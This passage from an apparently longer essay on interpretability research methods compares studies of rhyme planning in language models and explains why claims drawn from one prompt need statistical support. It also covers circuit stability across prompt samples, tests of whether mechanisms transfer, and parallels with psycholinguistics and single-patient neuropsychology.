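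An improvising model could also pass this test to some extent. If it keeps writing until a rhyming word fits and ends the line there, the line will suit the rhyme even though the model didn't plan it. The test is also more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, because it has no first line or steering to outweigh a weak hint in the second line. The two results are therefore compatible, since the words before the rhyme may favour it slightly, but not enough to matter when stronger cues are present.

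Better evidence comes from the middle of the line in Gemma 2 9B. After the word "enduring", the unsteered model prefers "every trick", but when steered towards words like "rain", it prefers "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that account for 59% to 93% of such shifts in the four couplets they analysed. These heads read from both the last word and the line break. The mid-line shifts could not occur if the model chose the ending only at the last token.

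Both studies also tested planning over a much shorter distance, using the choice between "a" and "an". A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to take the noun into account before writing the article. Hanna and Ameisen found that only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always chose "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the models worse on nouns that need "an", and amplifying those features made them better.

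Maar and colleagues report that steering towards another noun changed the article in all 23 models, including those with one billion parameters. But their questions were easier, because they kept only those that at least two of three small models could answer and began each prompt with two worked examples, one with "a" and one with "an". The averages used to compute the steering vector may also carry information about the article, in which case the model would not need to infer the article from the noun.

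### What counts as a plan, and at what size

The studies disagree partly because they apply the word "planning" to different things.

| Study | What it takes as evidence of planning | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Features for the ending are active before the line and affect both the ending and earlier words | Present in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with planned-word features in about half of the poems |
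| Nainani and colleagues | A feature promotes a specific later word, and suppressing it early changes the text up to that word | Absent in Gemma 2 2B on the carrot prompt |
| Jacopin | A plan is present at the line break, and interventions there change the ending | Not recovered in models up to 2.6 billion parameters |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the hidden state at the line break redirects the rhyme | Only in Gemma-3-27B |
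| Maar and colleagues | An early state affects the rhyme, and the words in between make that rhyme more likely | Present in all 23 models, weaker in small ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a later word or concept and also the words that make room for it | Forward planning in larger Qwen3 models, little backward planning |

Whether a model counts as planning a rhyme depends largely on whether representing the rhyming sound is enough. Nainani and colleagues found features for sounds in Gemma 2 2B, but their definition of a plan requires a feature for the specific word, such as "habit". Maar and colleagues count information about a group of rhyming words at the end of the first line as planning, if it also affects the words leading up to the rhyme. Their claim that planning is universal from one billion parameters upwards is therefore much weaker than a claim that every such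 model chooses "rabbit" before it starts the second line.

In the studies that compare model sizes, larger models mostly show stronger signs of planning. In Qwen3, forward planning increases with size, and backward planning increases more slowly. Maar and colleagues' measures generally rise with both size and instruction tuning. In Ma and Rui's study, the classifiers' advantage at the line break grows from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the largest. Jacopin's negative results also fit this trend, except that his interventions had a relatively larger effect in the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Both effects were too small to change the text.

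Studies differ on the minimum model size for planning, which may depend on the task. Nainani and colleagues found no plan for the carrot couplet in Gemma 2 2B, but found plans for some of the programming problems that the model solved. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. A feature for the "1" it would need later was already active when it wrote "sorted". Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket early, and its program failed.

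Size also doesn't predict which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B uses it in Maar and colleagues' experiments, but Llama-3.1-70B doesn't in Ma and Rui's. Tokenization might contribute, because Gemma treats a comma and the following line break as two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one. But the smaller Gemma-3 models also use two tokens, and patching the line break in those models had no effect.

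## How many sentences a claim needs

When Ma and Rui patched the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared 40% of the time with one pair of lines and 90% with another. A researcher who had tried only one pair would have had a clear result without knowing how much it varied from pair to pair. Every single-sentence experiment has this problem, but how much it matters depends on the claim.

### An exact effect on one prompt

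For one prompt and one intervention, a researcher can calculate the causal effect exactly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect of a component as

effect = Y(patched run) − Y(clean run)

where Y is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. Suppose "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 on "The Colosseum is in", and by only 1 when a certain feed-forward block carries its value from the Louvre prompt. The block's effect is then −3. Running the model again gives −3 again, because nothing in the calculation of the logits is left to chance. (In the rhyme experiments the models chose their words partly at random, so those experiments also needed several runs per prompt.)

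The uncertainty lies in moving to other prompts. Write the effect on prompt i as

effect(i) = μ + d(i)

where μ is the average effect over all the prompts the claim is about, and d(i) is the amount by which prompt i differs from that average. One prompt gives only the sum. An effect of −3 could mean that μ is −3 and the prompt is typical, or that μ is −0.5 and the prompt is unusual.

One prompt also gives no estimate of how much prompts vary. The usual estimate of the variance is

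Σ (effect(i) − mean)² / (n − 1), summed over the n prompts

and with n = 1 this is zero divided by zero. Repeating the run doesn't help, because d(i) stays the same.

With n randomly drawn prompts, the standard error of the average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of d. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small for each prompt and found that σ was often about half the average effect. If σ is half the average, the standard error is 50% of the average effect for one prompt, 25% for 4 prompts, 10% for 25 and 5% for 100. They also tested edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients instead of patching each connection. With this method, σ often exceeded the average effect, so the same precision would require more than four times as many prompts.

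### Counting successes

A prevalence claim requires recording only whether the effect occurs on each prompt. Suppose it occurs on all of n randomly drawn prompts. If the true share of prompts on which it occurs is p, the probability of this result is pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a share, sets the lower end of the 95% interval at the value of p for which this probability is 2.5%, reserving the other 2.5% for the upper end. The lower bound is therefore 0.025^(1/n).

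| Random prompts, all showing the effect | Lower bound on the true share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 25 | 86% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 368 | 99% |

If an effect appears on the only prompt tested, the exact 95% confidence interval for how often it occurs has a lower bound of 2.5%, so the result is compatible with an effect that occurs on one prompt in forty. If the effect appears on all 25 prompts tested, the lower bound is 86%. One failure among the 25 lowers it to 80%.

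These bounds assume that the researcher drew the prompts independently and at random from the population the claim covers. A sentence that someone wrote or picked is not a random draw, so even the 2.5% doesn't strictly apply to it. If an effect occurs on 10% of sentences and a researcher tries ten, the chance that at least one shows the effect is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the researcher publishes only a sentence that showed the effect, readers see one success in one attempt.

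The sentences also have to come from the population the claim is about. Random draws from the template "The [landmark] is in" support a claim about sentences of that form, but not about how often the same block supplies the city in travel articles.

### Eight tokens are not eight observations

"Summer is warm. Winter is cold." has eight tokens, so one might hope to treat it as a sample of eight. To see why this doesn't work, add a term for the token t:

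effect(i, t) = μ + d(i) + e(i, t)

Averaging over the eight tokens partly cancels the e terms, but all eight share the same d(i), so it stays in the average at full size.

The tokens have a lot in common. Seven of them can attend to "Summer", all eight come from the same short, simple text, and "is" and the full stop each occur twice. If ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between sentences, eight tokens are worth

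8 / (1 + 7ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 0.5, which is an invented value, that is about 1.8. A much longer sentence would never get above 2, but a hundred sentences of eight tokens would be worth about 178. More sentences therefore help far more than longer ones.

Comparisons within the sentence are still useful for other purposes. For instance, comparing the two full stops shows that the token alone doesn't determine where massive activations occur in LLaMA2-7B.

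### Claims that one case can settle

One valid case is enough to show that something can happen or to refute a claim that something always happens. For example, one prompt on which the indirect object circuit picks the wrong name disproves the claim that the circuit gets every such prompt right. But that one error is only weak evidence against the claim that the circuit gets 95% of them right.

The case must be valid, though. Jacopin's early code read hidden states at the wrong point in a layer, and testing more sentences would only have repeated the error. The case must also meet the claim's conditions. Gemma-2-9B has no massive activations when the BOS token is missing, but this doesn't refute a claim about the model under normal conditions.

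Researchers can easily turn an existence claim into a larger one, and Joshi and colleagues list several ways this happens. For example, a researcher finds a circuit that produces the behaviour and calls it "the" circuit, or finds that a component matters on the tested prompts and describes a general mechanism. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. This count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings.

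### How much circuits change with the sample

Averaging over many prompts doesn't guarantee a stable circuit either. The researcher averages each connection's effect across the prompts and keeps the connections whose average passes a threshold, so a small change in an average can add a connection to the circuit or remove one.

Méloux and colleagues measured how much this matters for three tasks: indirect objects, "greater-than" completions of years, and agreement between subject and verb. They used a refined version of edge attribution patching and changed the prompts in three ways:

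- **Bootstrap:** draw a new dataset from the original prompts, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some prompts occur several times and others not at all.
- **New prompts:** generate a fresh dataset of the same kind.
- **Paraphrase:** reword the prompts.

The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New prompts | Paraphrase |
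|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
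| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of 100 connections each with a similarity of 0.561 share about 72 connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its similarity averages at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of the eight combinations in the table reaches 0.8.

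Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuits more than replacing them with new ones does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt. But new prompts bring sampling noise too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The original datasets may also differ from the new ones in size or content. On the indirect object task, Llama-3.2-1B circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs, compared with 15% for circuits from new prompts.

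Some of the unstable circuits are therefore also bad circuits, and their instability is weak evidence about good ones. The clearest evidence that good circuits can be unstable comes from GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the bootstrap circuits agreed with the full model on 89% of inputs but their similarity was only 0.67.

Changing the method's settings can have an even larger effect. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations and compared each resulting circuit with the most central of the seven. In the worst case on the indirect object task, the two circuits had nine and six connections and shared one, a similarity of 0.071. With such small circuits, a few borderline connections can change the result completely. As in the copying study, circuits with different connections can perform alike. On the greater-than task, two circuits with 10 and 28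 connections shared three, a similarity of 0.086, yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of inputs.

The variation also has limits. Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small while changing several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections (1.4%) appeared in any circuit, although very few appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A researcher could therefore report how often each connection appears instead of presenting one circuit as the answer.

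Méloux and colleagues calculated exact effects only in GPT-2 small, and all their circuits come from one family of methods. Other methods may be more stable, but they also require averaging over a limited set of prompts and choosing which connections to keep.

### Prompts that look alike but use different circuits

Resampling measures variation within one kind of prompt. But what looks like one kind may be several. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied this by dividing a task into subtasks and comparing their circuits. (This is Alan Sun, who is not one of the researchers of that name who studied massive activations.)

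Sun avoids the threshold by giving every connection a score instead of keeping or dropping it:

c(e) = average of (L without connection e − L with the full model)

where L is a measure of performance. To compare two subtasks, he ranks all connections by their scores in each and calculates the rank correlation. A model is circuit stable on a task if the average correlation between subtasks exceeds a chosen value, for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

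For addition, Sun used problems in which each number has one to eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. In Gemma-2-2B, a correlation of at least 0.6 sorts them into roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends on the cutoff. At 0.4 there is only one family, and as the cutoff approaches 1 every subtask becomes its own family. Each subtask has only one measured circuit, so the comparison doesn't show how closely two samples from the same subtask would agree.

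Still, the families correspond to a difference in the model's behaviour. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change their sum, but in some cases it changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%. Someone who studied only "48291 + 37 =" might describe how the model adds when the first number is longer, and wrongly assume that it adds the same way for "37 + 48291 =".

A second experiment tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on true-or-false expressions. In expressions that contain only "not", "True" and "False", extra parentheses don't change the answer. Yet they lowered the model's accuracy by 40%, and its circuits with and without parentheses differed significantly. When an expression also contains "and", we should expect the circuits to differ, because parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, but "(not True) and False" is false. A change of circuit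 is therefore a fault only if the edit leaves the problem unchanged.

Sun also found that circuits became more stable when larger models reasoned step by step about statements on sport. He divided those statements at random, so this result measures variation between samples, much as the bootstrap does. All of this evidence linking different circuits with uneven accuracy is correlational, because Sun didn't change the circuits to see whether accuracy changed too. He also acknowledges that two different circuits can carry out the same procedure.

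### When a finding should carry over

In several proposals from 2025 and 2026, researchers try to specify what else must be true for a finding to hold on other inputs or in other models.

Joshi and colleagues borrow the idea of transportability from research on causation, where it concerns the conditions under which an effect measured in one setting also holds in another. A researcher has to name what differs between the settings and explain why the difference shouldn't matter. The data must also contain the right variation. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, a researcher can't use those texts to tell which of the two a component responds to. The original prompts about Mary and John had this weakness, because only one name was ever repeated. Joshi and colleagues offer transportability as a research programme, and it is still an open question whether it can predict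 which prompts a finding will cover.

A direct test is to move the supposed mechanism into another prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, did this with attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 when the task was adding or subtracting clock times, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of task. Restoring the most important head's normal activations over the prompt reversed 82% of the loss. A classifier could also identify the kind of task from the heads' activations. Many researchers would say on this evidence that the head helps to select the operation.

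Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the activations carried the instruction to add, the model should have moved towards the answer for addition. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where the copied activations came from a prompt with the same operation. The patch had moved something general about the prompt, so the first rise was not evidence that the activations carried the instruction to add.

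Quirke ran the full test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer of the operation. This negative result is limited because a mechanism could depend on several components that the patch didn't include. The method did detect known transferable states in two other settings, though in one of these, a small model trained for the purpose, it worked for only one of three training runs. Quirke calculated confidence intervals only for later experiments, not for the main results. The study does establish that repairing a prompt with its own activations cannot replace trying a second prompt.

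Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond: function, position, timing, connections, and the region of weight or activation space they occupy. He tested timing and position on heads that attend to the preceding token in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine versions of each model that differed in their random starting values.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time, after about 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. So the claim that such a head forms early in training held across models much better than a claim about which layer it is in.

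Trott's study is an easy case for carrying findings from one model to another, because all the models come from one family and had the same training data, and he measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. He argues that if findings can't carry over even here, there is little hope for more complicated mechanisms. Even if automated methods soon let researchers analyse every new model instead of extrapolating, Trott argues, someone would still need to describe how the resulting circuits resemble one another.

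### Chosen words and single patients

Psychologists had a similar argument decades earlier about language experiments, which typically have many people respond to a small set of words. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized researchers who tested whether their results would hold for other people but treated their words as if they were the whole language. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A difference between nouns and verbs, for instance, might come from a few unusual nouns, and testing more people on the same nouns would only make the mistaken conclusion look more certain.

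Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to see how often they produce a significant result when there is no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that consider only people or only words exceeded the intended error rate at least tenfold. A test meant to be wrong 5% of the time would then be wrong half the time or more. The remedy associated with Clark combines the two test statistics, F1 for people and F2 for words:

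min F′ = F1 · F2 / (F1 + F2)

The combined test statistic is always smaller than either of the two separate statistics, so the combined result is significant only if the evidence is strong across both people and words. Schuurman (2011) describes an effect that was significant across people and nearly significant across words, but far from significant in the combined test (p = 0.195).

Forster and Dickinson found the remedy very conservative when words differ little. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argue that researchers have often misunderstood the original criticism. As Schuurman summarizes their position, experimenters don't always draw words at random, and carefully matching the words in each condition removes much of the bias. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends multilevel models instead, which estimate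 the variation between people and between words together.

In interpretability, sentences take the place of words. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts generated from 15 templates, which is a large sample for a claim about other names but a sample of only 15 for a claim about other wordings. Matching helps here too, because comparing the Colosseum prompt with the Louvre prompt cancels everything the two have in common. This makes the measured difference trustworthy for this pair, but it doesn't make the pair representative of other sentences.

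The case for studying individuals comes from research on brain damage. Neuropsychologists use the abilities that patients lose to infer how the healthy mind works. Caramazza (1986) defended single-patient studies in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems*, and he went further in the title of his conference paper from the same year, claiming that valid inferences "are Only Possible for Single-Patient Studies". Two patients with the same diagnosis may have damage to different mental processes, so their average may describe neither of them. A researcher would have to examine each patient separately before knowing that averaging is safe.

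Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989) reject this conclusion in *The case against the case against group studies*. They consider the contrast between single cases and groups unprofitable and think it is more useful to ask how to form abstractions from the data.

Franco and colleagues argue that a circuit averaged over two groups of prompts may not be the circuit for any prompt. Their argument closely resembles Caramazza's. But to draw conclusions about everyone from one patient, Caramazza also has to assume that all healthy people have roughly the same mental architecture. That assumption doesn't transfer well to prompts, because a single-sentence study doesn't establish whether a model handles all prompts with the same mechanism. GPT-2 small's circuits differed by name order, and Gemma-2-2B's differed by the length of the numbers.

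Interpretability researchers can also run the same model on as many prompts as their budget allows, whereas neuropsychologists can't study a thousand patients with the same brain. Researchers can trace each prompt separately, as Caramazza recommended for patients, and then count how many show the same mechanism, which answers Clark's objection to generalizing from the particular sentences tested.

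### From one sentence to a general claim

Suppose a researcher has found that a certain feed-forward block raises the logit of "Rome" on "The Colosseum is in". The following steps show how far the finding extends:

1. **State the scope.** Write down which inputs and models the claim covers, whether it concerns one case, a share or every case, and whether the input includes a BOS token. If the claim is only that the block does this on the Colosseum prompt, one valid experiment is enough and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
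2. **Edit one element at a time.** Replace the landmark, then the preposition, then add a full stop, and predict each result beforehand. Deleting the first full stop from the summer sentence is an edit of this kind. If two elements change together, the result doesn't show which one mattered.
3. **Vary the wording.** Try "The city where the Colosseum stands is" and other forms that ask for the same fact. Report the number of wordings separately from the number of landmarks. If the block seems to stop working, copy its activations between the two wordings, with a control, before concluding that the mechanism is different.
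4. **Sample a corpus.** Draw sentences at random from text that fits the scope, preferably one per document, because sentences from the same document resemble each other. Choose the number in advance. If all of them show the effect, 25 sentences support a share of at least 86%, and 100 support at least 96%. Report every failure.
5. **Search for failures.** A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of a problem that affects 1% of sentences. Write prompts that should break the explanation, or use an automated search like the one for the indirect object circuit. The failures found this way can refute "always", but they don't show how common failures are.
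6. **Change the model.** Begin with versions that differ only in their random starting values, if they exist, then try other sizes and other families. Decide beforehand whether the same function is enough or whether the block must also sit at a similar depth. A thousand sentences in one model are still a sample of one model, so a claim about language models in general requires counting models as step 4 counts sentences.
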